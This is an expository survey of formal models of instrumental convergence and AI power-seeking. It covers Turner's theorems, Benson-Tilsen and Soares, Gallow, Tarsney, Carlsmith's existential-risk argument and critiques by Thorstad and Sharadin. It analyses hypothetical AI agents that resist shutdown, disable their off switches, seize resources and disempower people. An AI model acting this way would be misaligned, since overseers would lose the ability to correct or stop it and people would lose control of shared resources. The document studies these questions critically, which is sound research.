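Turner had earlier defended the study of optimal policies against a critic who thought it misguided. He replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so it is worth knowing what that policy would do. He added that anyone who thinks a design is dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should be able to explain why training will stop short of it. He also argued that we can sometimes rule out what a capable agent will do without knowing its exact plan. For example, we can be confident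 that a chess champion won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves, even if we can't predict his opening. Similarly, if even we can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying on, a capable agent should see it too.

Turner granted that the proofs he had in mind cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state in a table, and that nobody uses these algorithms for serious tasks. He wasn't sure what held for other methods. The critic answered that almost none of the proofs apply to methods that approximate those values, including the neural networks people actually train. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would also be impossibly complex, so it may tell us little about an agent with limited computing power. Turner later conceded that he had been wrong to dismiss this objection. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan by applying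 an internal utility function to the outcomes they foresee.

This concession weakens the chess argument less than it weakens the argument about convergence. An agent that is far from optimal can still recognize that it can't make coffee if it is switched off. But it must pursue a goal by considering consequences, and training may or may not produce an agent that does this.

Researchers could use retargetability to study training without first determining what the agent wants. They could run the same training algorithm many times in a simulated world, permute the rewards between runs, and count how often the resulting policies keep their options open. If permuting the rewards rarely changed which outcomes the policies reached, Theorem 3.6 would give no reason to expect most trained policies to keep their options open, however many of the optimal policies for those rewards did.

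## Resource, choice and decision-tree models

The theorems on optimal and trained agents describe what happens when we permute rewards or utilities. Other researchers have modelled instrumental convergence without rewards that accumulate from state to state. Their results partly conflict, for example on whether an agent with random goals will tend to protect its own survival, and most of the conflict comes from different assumptions about goals.

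### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents one of the earliest models to deal with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among the regions. Some actions need resources and some produce them. A resource can be energy or matter, or a technique for turning some resources into others. What happens in a region depends only on its present state and the agent's action there, so regions affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources.

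The agent's utility is a sum of values, one for the final state of each region:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same value to every state of that region. The model is a test of whether an agent that is indifferent to the region people occupy would leave it alone.

A *cheap lunch* is a course of action that yields new resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Making solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels later produce more than was used. By Theorem 1, if an optimal strategy leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, then some optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Adding the cheap lunch to the original strategy uses nothing the agent needs and changes nothing it values, so the strategy remains optimal.

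This still allows the agent to choose another optimal strategy that takes nothing. Theorem 2 rules that out when the resources are useful. Let *u* be the highest value the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from this one. If the cheap lunch supplies enough for a strategy worth more than *u*, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because a strategy that takes none achieves at most *u*. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference in value between any two of the region's states.

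Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, though it may give some regions more weight than others.

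Suppose there are two regions. Away starts as 0, 0, 0, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. People live in Home, which starts as 1, 0, 1, and each 1 there is worth *w*. The agent's main options are:

| What the agent does | Final 1s in Away | Final 1s in Home | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Home alone | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2*w* |
| Burn all of Home | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Burn only Home's 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2*w* |
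| Use energy from Away to change Home's 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3*w* |

Leaving Home alone is never best, because burning its one 0 always adds 1 to the total. If *w* is below 0.5, the agent burns all of Home. If *w* is between 0.5 and 1, it burns only the 0. If *w* is above 1, it burns its own bits to turn Home's 0 into a 1. People who wanted their region to stay as it was would be disappointed in every case. (Theorem 3 guarantees that the agent burns something in Home only when *w* is below 2/3, since the gain in Away is 2 and Home's states differ in value by up to 3*w*.)

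This result depends on several assumptions. Extra resources never take an action away from the agent, so they can't harm it. Only final states have value, so it doesn't matter how or how quickly the agent reaches them. The people in Home also can't strike back in Away. They could resist only by reducing the agent's resources, and taking theirs might then no longer bring a net gain. Finally, the agent must find an optimal strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave like this. They can also represent the agent's death or self-improvement only crudely, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on.

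Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful machine would probably gain by stripping the Earth of its resources, though they treat this as an empirical question. They estimate that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. They argue that richer sources of energy in space would not protect the Earth, because an agent that can use both will do so unless stripping the Earth takes more resources than it yields. Likewise, the agent in their model trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force, although some critics expected trade to keep powerful machines cooperative.

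Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems apply to every utility function that meets their conditions. The two don't count utility functions or put a distribution over them, so the theorems don't show how many meet the conditions.

### Random desires and even odds

Some goals don't meet the conditions. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a hoard of resources, since collecting them would delay the milk. The example comes from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who asks in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) which choices we should expect from an agent whose desires we know nothing about.

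Even a useful thing may not be worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to acquire and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent machine could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the machine's desires.

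Gallow calls his agent Sia. A *world* is a complete way that things could turn out, and a function *D* gives each world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. We treat these numbers as independent random draws, all with the same average and each symmetric about it. Sia chooses the act *A* with the highest expected utility,

$$\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world *W* if Sia does *A*.

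In most of the analysis, a world also includes a record of what Sia did, so two different acts never lead to the same world. This resembles the coffee robot example, where once a log of past actions was added, it was no longer true that most reward functions favoured staying on. Gallow defends including the record with a case in which Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi and could take a break to use humanity's atoms for something else. Gallow argues that we shouldn't rule out in advance that Sia would prefer not to take the break.

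By his Proposition 3, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, whatever the two acts are. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the random draws, and the weights add up to zero. If we reflect every draw about the average, so that a world above the average falls equally far below it and vice versa, the difference changes sign. The reflected desires are exactly as likely as the originals, so Sia is equally likely to prefer either act. In a single choice between accepting shutdown and resisting it, she is therefore as likely to prefer accepting as resisting.

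### Gallow's three biases

With three or more acts, the odds need not be equal. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow proves this for draws from a single normal distribution, and measures how little an act leaves to chance by

$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin flip between two worlds. A coin flip averages two independent draws, so it is less likely than a single draw to be very good or very bad. If Sia has two acts with certain results and one coin flip, the coin flip is best about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. The uncertain act is always best at least 25% of the time, however many worlds it spreads its probability over. With *n* acts, the minimum is $1/2^{n-1}$.

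Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. In his example, Sia will receive either *a* or *b*. Beforehand, it can keep its desires or adopt new ones that are certain to make it choose *a*. There are four worlds:

| | Gets *a* | Gets *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its desires | Possible | Possible |
| Changes its desires | Certain after the change | Never happens |

Sia therefore compares one world, in which it changes and gets *a*, with the better of the two worlds in which it doesn't change. If the values of these three worlds are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. If it cared only about what it received, not its own desires, it would be indifferent half the time, when it already preferred *a*, and would keep its desires the other half. If a coin flip settled ties,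 it would keep its desires with probability 3/4.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author deny that rationality favours keeping one's goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to it. Gallow's calculation applies before the change, when Sia ranks whole worlds by its present desires, and by that standard the change is often a mistake. Someone who accepts the calculation can still ask whether an agent breaks any rule of rationality by dropping a goal, since it no longer has that goal afterwards.

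The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days and ends as soon as Sia takes one. If Sia waits for nine days, it must take the tenth prize. Each prize is equally likely to be the one Sia wants most, so Sia takes the first day's prize with probability 1/10 and waits with probability 9/10. This is consistent with Proposition 3, because Sia is still equally likely to prefer either of any two particular plans, such as taking the first prize and taking the fourth.

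A bias towards keeping choices open need not be a bias towards survival, even though a dead agent can make no further choices. Gallow's counterexample is Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Even with a limit of two rounds, if Sia's desires are drawn independently from a normal distribution, it plays the first round about 64% of the time. This is because there is only one way to take the safe option at once, while playing leaves open both stopping after one round and going on to a second. Sia is also as likely to favour a world in which it dies as one in which it lives.

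Gallow finds no bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, which covers survival, better reasoning, better technology and resources. He even thinks the bias against chance could count against self-improvement, because Sia can't be sure what it would choose once it was cleverer. He also warns that "more likely" may not mean "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

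### An objection about first steps

Even odds between any two plans do not imply even odds between their first steps. A reader of an earlier draft, titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, asked Gallow to imagine an agent with a million steps in which to edit a long list of numbers. It could make small edits throughout, or spend its first step on better technology and then make edits ten times as large. Either of any two complete plans might be equally likely to be the better one, yet almost every optimal plan could still begin with the better technology. The example of the ten prizes has the same structure.

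Gallow replied that he had no idea what would happen in a case like this. More plans might begin with technology, which would favour it, but those plans might also be less predictable, which would count against it. The reader then changed the case so that better technology affected neither the number of plans nor their predictability, and said the technology would still be worth having.

Whether the reader is right depends on whether desires are independent across worlds, an assumption other readers also questioned. Suppose Sia can choose a short lever, which moves a dial one degree up or down, or a long one, which moves it ten degrees up or down. If the four final settings have independent values from the same distribution, each lever is best half the time. If instead nearby settings have almost the same value and distant ones have independent values, the short lever effectively offers one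 value and the long lever offers two, so the long lever is best about two thirds of the time.

The second assumption seems more realistic, for the same reason that similar states in Thorstad's Dreamland should have similar values. Gallow's even odds for technology and resources therefore depend a good deal on how he samples desires. However, an agent that wanted the dial to stay near its current position would choose the short lever, so we still need to know something about what such agents want.

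### Decision trees and three grades of convergence

Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, drops the assumption of independence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The paper describes a situation as a decision tree, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. There are at least three outcomes, and a *lottery* assigns a probability to each. From any point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it can bring about, one for each strategy it could follow. The agent may also choose between strategies at random, so it can obtain any mixture of two lotteries in the set.

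The agent has a utility function over final outcomes and maximises its expected value, without discounting. A *random agent* draws its utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions. First, a utility function stays equally likely when its utilities are permuted among the outcomes, which is the symmetry behind the orbits of Turner and colleagues. Second, every region of possible utility functions has some probability. Third, the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If two options are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random.

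Tarsney then defines three grades of convergence for any way of ranking positions in a tree. They describe how a random agent chooses between two positions when one ranks above the other:

| Grade | The random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Weak | It is at least as likely to choose the higher position |
| Strict | It is more likely to choose the higher position |
| Absolute | It chooses the higher position with probability 1 |

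The claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions, so a ranking fails if one such distribution is an exception.

### Four ways to have more power

An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways, two of which use the idea of an interior. A lottery is in the *interior* of a set if moving a little probability from any outcome to any other still gives a lottery in the set.

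| Relation | One position has more power than another if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Its lotteries include all of the other's and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | All of the other's lotteries are in the interior of its own set | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we permute the outcomes in the other's lotteries | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we permute the outcomes in the other's lotteries | Strict |

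Proposition 1 covers the case where the larger set contains every lottery in the smaller set. The best lottery in the smaller set is also available in the larger one, so no agent strictly prefers the smaller set. The larger set also contains some lottery *l* that the smaller set doesn't. Because the smaller set includes its boundary and every mixture of its lotteries, a flat surface can separate it from *l*. That surface corresponds to a utility function for which *l* is better than anything in the smaller set. The same is true for slightly different utility functions, and together these functions have positive probability. The random agent is therefore more likely to choose the larger set.

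An optimal agent won't always choose the position with more options. Suppose one position offers only coffee and another offers coffee or tea. An agent that prefers tea takes the second position, while one that prefers coffee is indifferent between the positions and tosses a coin. If agents are equally likely to prefer either drink and never value the two equally, they choose the second position 3/4 of the time.

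Interiority removes these ties (Proposition 2). The best lottery in the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger set, so the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more without leaving the larger set. The resulting lottery is strictly better than anything in the smaller set. This works for every utility function except those that value all outcomes equally, which have probability zero.

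Interiority describes resources that help with any goal. Suppose a poorly equipped robot can choose one of three outcomes and has a 50% chance of bringing it about, with a 25% chance of each of the others. More computing power could raise the 50% to 80% and lower the other two chances to 10% each. Every random agent would then choose the extra computing power if it could get it without giving anything up. Tarsney admits that assuming any real resource helps with every goal takes quite a bit of idealisation.

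Both relations rarely hold in practice, because nearly every real choice gives something up. For example, the coffee robot's only lottery after shutdown is Off for certain, while if it keeps running it can have any mixture of Coffee and Tea, so neither set of lotteries includes the other. But if we swap Off with Coffee, the shutdown lottery becomes Coffee for certain, which is in the running robot's set. Running therefore has more power by permuted inclusion.

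Proposition 3 then guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to keep running as to accept shutdown. (In this small example, running is in fact strictly likelier.) The guarantee can't be stronger in general, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway. Tarsney gives a case like this:

| Option | Coffee | Tea | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
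| Up | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |

Swapping Coffee and Tea turns Up into Down's first lottery, so Down has more power by permuted inclusion. But every agent that prefers coffee to tea goes up, and those that prefer tea go down. The second lottery gives the agents that prefer tea a better outcome, but they would have gone down without it, so Up and Down remain equally likely to be chosen.

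Permuted interiority excludes such cases by requiring extra lotteries in every direction. Some of these lotteries will attract agents that would otherwise have slightly preferred the weaker position, so more agents prefer the stronger position than the weaker one. This is the idea behind Proposition 4, that permuted interiority is strictly convergent.

Power by permuted interiority isn't absolutely convergent, because a permuted copy may be no use to a particular agent. Suppose one position gives a 60% chance of Coffee, 20% of Tea and 20% of Off. Another starts from 20% Coffee, 60% Tea and 20% Off, and lets the agent move up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. The second position has more power in this sense, but an agent that cares only about coffee will choose the first.

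### Survival, costs and risks

Tarsney uses inclusion to support the claim that survival is a convergent goal, although Gallow found no bias towards survival. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, the lotteries available to it include the dead agent's and usually others. The same reasoning applies to free information, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't.

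Gallow and Tarsney get different results because they distinguish outcomes differently. In Gallow's model, a world includes what Sia did, so dying and surviving without doing anything are different worlds, and Sia may value them differently. Tarsney treats them as the same outcome if they have the same effects. This is another version of the dispute over what counts as a state. Tarsney's assumption suits an agent that cares only about results, but an agent that also cares about its own actions or existence could prefer death to an idle life.

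Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Any ability that has no drawbacks is useful to have, including the ability to dance the Macarena, but we shouldn't expect superintelligent machines to spend their time dancing. Tarsney grants that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary, but points out that they also have implications for risk. Suppose an agent's best lottery is worth 0.6 in its present position and 0.9 in a more powerful one, and that trying to reach the more powerful position carries a probability *p* of an outcome worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile if 0.9(1 − *p*) is more than 0.6, that is, if *p* is below 1/3. Under interiority, almost every random agent will accept some risk to gain power, though for some the acceptable risk may be tiny.

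An agent might also be averse to seeking power itself, regardless of the outcomes it leads to. Tarsney concedes that no goal would then be absolutely convergent, since the aversion could outweigh any gain. He suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold if we know nothing about the agent, because it would be just as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. This argument doesn't apply once designers influence what the agent prefers.

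### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. A single score for power that could rank any two positions would be more useful, but Proposition 5 shows that there is no such score that random agents tend to follow.

The proof compares two ways of influencing the same outcomes. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position, *Remove*, lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. Another position, *Raise*, lets it increase the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

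An easily pleased agent gives one of the ten outcomes a utility of 0 and the other nine a utility of 1. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other nine a utility of 0.

| Agent | Expected utility of Remove | Expected utility of Raise |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | **1** | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | **1/4** |

The easily pleased agent uses Remove to eliminate the one bad outcome. With Raise, it would still have a 1/12 chance of getting that outcome. The hard-to-please agent can eliminate only one of nine bad outcomes with Remove, while Raise gives it a 3/12 chance of getting the outcome it wants.

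Suppose random agents are nearly always easily pleased, with each of the ten outcomes equally likely to be the bad one. This distribution is symmetric across outcomes, and including a small chance of every other kind of utility function makes it meet Tarsney's remaining conditions. Nearly all of these agents choose Remove. If the distribution instead consists mostly of hard-to-please agents, nearly all choose Raise. A complete ranking must place Remove above Raise, below it or level with it, and each of these rankings fails for at least one of the two distributions. Even a tie fails, because it would require agents to be equally likely to choose either option.

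Some scores can still rank the pair, but they don't predict what every kind of random agent will do. One score Tarsney considers takes the highest probability with which the agent can bring about some outcome in a given set, then averages this over every set of outcomes. It gives Raise about 0.583 and Remove about 0.555. Another score averages the best expected utility over independent uniform utilities, much as POWER averages optimal values. It also favours Raise, by 0.568 to 0.545, but easily pleased agents still choose Remove. POWER can rank every pair of states only relative to a chosen distribution of reward functions.

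The two agents want different kinds of power, one to protect against a few bad outcomes and the other to improve its chance of a few good ones. Tarsney adds that an agent whose utilities mostly cluster near 0 or 1 would mainly want to secure some outcome in the upper group and would care little about which one. If we know nothing about which kind of agent we have, we can't say which position it will prefer.

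### The exception for near-absolute power

*Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can obtain any lottery, including the one it most prefers, so no other position is better for any agent. Easily pleased and hard-to-please agents no longer disagree, because absolute power both protects against bad outcomes and gives access to good ones.

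Real agents could at most come close to absolute power. Suppose an agent could bring about any of the ten outcomes it chose with a probability of 99%, with the remaining 1% divided equally among the other nine. A hard-to-please agent would then have an expected utility of 0.99, compared with 0.25 from Raise. An easily pleased agent would have an expected utility of about 0.999, slightly less than the 1 it gets from Remove, so it would still choose Remove. But it would lose almost nothing by taking near-absolute power instead. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power should be nearly as attractive as absolute power to any agent that maximises expected utility. The two are close in expected utility, but even a tiny difference can determine which option such an agent chooses.

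How far an agent would go to obtain such power depends on what it already has and what it would have to give up or risk. To exchange Raise for near-absolute power, the hard-to-please agent could accept a risk of up to about 75% of ending up with nothing. The easily pleased agent would accept no risk to give up Remove. Tarsney expects most agents to be tempted unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up or risk a great deal.

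He therefore thinks convergence would be most informative about machines with a good chance of gaining control over nearly everything. It would be much less informative about machines in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and closes off some options, such as a quiet private life.

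## From keeping options open to taking power from people

Tarsney's propositions describe which positions an agent would prefer, but not what happens to everyone else when it gets them. The argument that power-seeking machines could be catastrophic needs further premises. Joseph Carlsmith lists them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

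Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. His six premises cover the period up to 2070. The right-hand column below largely follows Thorstad's reading of where instrumental convergence enters the argument.

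| | Premise | Role of instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | None |
| 2 | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | None |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | If power helps with most goals, few useful goals are safe |
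| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (over $1 trillion in total, say) | Systems with faulty goals have a reason to seek power |
| 5 | This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Systems that avoid shutdown are harder to stop |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | None |

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of six conditional probabilities. Carlsmith estimated the conclusion's probability at about 5% in April 2021 and raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Six premises with a probability of about 61% each would give 5%. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the conclusion's probability.

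Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is about *misaligned* behaviour, which is unintended behaviour caused by a problem with a system's objectives, not by incompetence. He gives the example of a system that controls an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms its objectives lead it to supply only one. This could do a lot of harm, but it isn't power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or if it resisted its operators' attempts to take it off the grid. Carlsmith hypothesises that when a misaligned APS system plans strategically in pursuit of faulty objectives, we should expect it, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances.

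Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a grid controller that never considers plans for gaining power. But the controller's model of the world would be good enough to show that power would help it meet its objectives, and he suspects it would be hard to train a system that consistently ignores this.

Many people seem to have little interest in power, which looks like evidence against the hypothesis. Carlsmith replies that their interest depends on their circumstances. Few people would devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI system that could gain power as easily might do so. He says, though, that this step in the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

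### Three claims about pursuing power

Thorstad thinks that the argument depends on a much stronger version of instrumental convergence than its defenders usually support. He separates three claims:

1. **Goal Realization.** Certain things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
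3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Bostrom's thesis consists of the first two claims and an inference from one to the other. Thorstad objects to this inference because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The inference from the second claim to the third is even harder to justify. Most people pursue money to some degree, but very few want to control the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

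Carlsmith's premises don't quite require the third claim. Premise 4 says that *some* deployed systems will seek power, and premise 5 is about the combined effect of their actions. Suppose developers deployed a thousand kinds of APS system and ten of them sought dangerous amounts of power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would be false, because most systems would be harmless, but premise 4 could still be true. A defender who relies on this weaker claim must explain why any systems would seek dangerous amounts of power without appealing to a general tendency among intelligent agents.

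### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

The theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that, in certain environments, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad calls using this result to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit "premise shifting". If an agent already has a goal whose achievement would disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown makes it harder to stop. This supports premise 5 by answering the objection that people could switch a dangerous system off. It doesn't show that an agent would try to disempower anyone, because a coffee robot could also avoid shutdown by making such good coffee that nobody wanted to switch it off.

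Turner and colleagues connect keeping options open to taking power from people by conjecturing that very patient optimal agents will usually gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad considers two ways of supporting this conjecture. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. He replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people might also close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also value its options without being willing to cause a catastrophe to preserve them.

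The second way is to appeal to POWER directly, but POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad concludes that we can't infer that an agent would harm people until we know its goals.

This is a good objection to inferring a catastrophe from the theorems, but avoiding shutdown and disempowering people are not entirely separate. A working off switch gives people power over a machine, and a machine that disables the switch takes that power away. The loss is minor if the machine only makes coffee, but serious if it runs a country's electrical grid. Thorstad accepts that the theorems would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. Whether they would see it that way depends on how many people could shut them down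 and how determined those people were, and the theorems don't model either.

*The Veto Variable* argues more directly that an agent with a settled goal does worse the more likely people are to override it. This assumes that the agent expects no useful corrections from them. The argument also shows only that the agent has an incentive, and doesn't predict what it will do.

### More resources than what?

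For most goals, both taking control from people and quietly carrying on with the task are better than being switched off. The danger depends on how taking control compares with carrying on. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes this kind of comparison central to his criticism of Bostrom. He starts from a widely accepted view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it *promotes* one of the agent's goals, and then asks what "promotes" means.

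The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. But more likely than what? Sharadin shows that several natural baselines give absurd results. One of them is the probability of success just before the agent acts. Suppose an academic wants tenure and has three possible plans:

| Plan | Probability of choosing it | Probability of tenure if chosen |
|---|---|---|
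| Publish regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Publish sporadically | 10% | 75% |
| Never publish | 2% | 0.1% |

Before the academic chooses, the probability of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75%, so it works against the goal relative to this baseline, even though it is far better than not publishing at all.

Sharadin avoids the problem by always comparing one action with another. Doing φ *rather than* ψ promotes a goal *G* if

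$$P(G \mid \varphi) > P(G \mid \psi).$$

If promotion is comparative, publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons are then comparative too. For almost any goal he might have, a man has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but this gives us no cause to avoid him unless those are likely to be his only two choices.

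Sharadin applies the same test to Bostrom's claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources:

| Acquiring extreme resources rather than | Does this promote almost any goal? | Is the resulting reason dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| No resources | Yes | Only if the agent must choose between the two |
| Moderate resources | No | Yes |

The comparison with no resources is plausible, but agents would rarely have to make that choice, and Sharadin points out that people could prevent it by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. The comparison with moderate resources would be dangerous if it held, but he thinks it fails for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also helped develop another account, on which an action promotes a goal if it brings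 the world closer to what the goal describes, but he argues that this account doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

The gum example works because the goal is easy and immediate. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips is a harder case, since it could always use more resources to check its count again. Suppose it would succeed with probability 99.9% using moderate resources and 99.99% using extreme ones. By Sharadin's definition, taking the extreme amount promotes its goal, but the reason to take it is weak. If trying to take the extra resources carried more than about a 0.09% risk of complete failure, the agent would do better not to try. Sharadin expects dangerous convergent reasons to be very weak where they exist. Their weakness would protect people from an agent that faces real opposition, but would do less to protect them from one that could take the resources at almost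 no risk.

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a much stronger reason to keep acquiring resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that a large share of possible goals are like this. He adds that Bostrom can't assume it, because Bostrom's argument isn't supposed to depend on knowing what the agent wants.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues compare pairs of options, so they don't need a baseline, but their results also depend on which options are compared. For the coffee robot, most reward functions favoured running over shutting down. Suppose instead that the robot could either run with its switch in place or disable the switch first, without losing any reward. With the coffee function at γ = 0.9, coffee is worth 8.1 and being off is worth 0. Disabling the switch would gain the robot 0.081 if there were a 1% chance that the owner would press it before the robot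 made coffee, and nothing if the owner would never press it.

### When one agent's power costs another's

Whether an agent that gains power takes it from others depends partly on how the others respond. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the others would agree. By his definition, they all have absolute power at the same time, because each could bring about any possible order with certainty.

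This changes if they want different things and refuse to give way. One person can then be sure of getting anchovies only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney concludes that power must be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, and that an agent seeking power will also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. He leaves open exactly when this happens.

A small example shows how the answer depends on the agents' goals. Suppose a person and a robot share a machine that will make either coffee or tea from now on, with the same drink for both. Each gives each drink a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and whoever controls the machine picks the drink they value more. The controller then gets 2/3 on average, the expected value of the larger of two draws. What the other one gets depends on how the two sets of values are related:

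| Relation between the goals | Person's average if the person controls the machine | Person's average if the robot does | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Independent | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Opposed (each one's value is 1 minus the other's) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

By symmetry, the robot gains exactly what the person loses when it takes control. The middle row is the important one for AI because it shows that the robot's preferences don't have to be opposed to the person's. If they are merely unrelated, the robot still has a reason to take control, and the person is worse off when it does.

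The person in the top row loses nothing on average, but only because the robot's goal happens to be the same drink. If the person's tastes changed, the robot would keep making the old drink. Tarsney's paper measures power by the outcomes a person can bring about, and by that measure the person has still lost all power over the machine.

Scarcity also matters. With a second machine, the person and the robot could each choose their own drink, and both would get 2/3 regardless of how their goals were related. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, by contrast, energy that the agent takes from people's region is gone for good, so the conflict is built into the model.

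As an example of rivalry among trained agents, Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team a direct reward for touching objects. The hiders still learned to take the ramps and lock them in place. They had no obvious use for the ramps, but the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. The result is evidence about agents with opposed goals, since OpenAI had set the teams against each other, but it doesn't show how agents with merely unrelated goals would behave.

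Formal work on POWER has mostly considered one agent at a time. An exception is POWERplay, a set of software tools that Edouard Harris released at Gladstone AI in 2022. According to *The Veto Variable*, the tools measure power-seeking incentives in reinforcement-learning environments, including some with several agents.

### Permuted values and trained values

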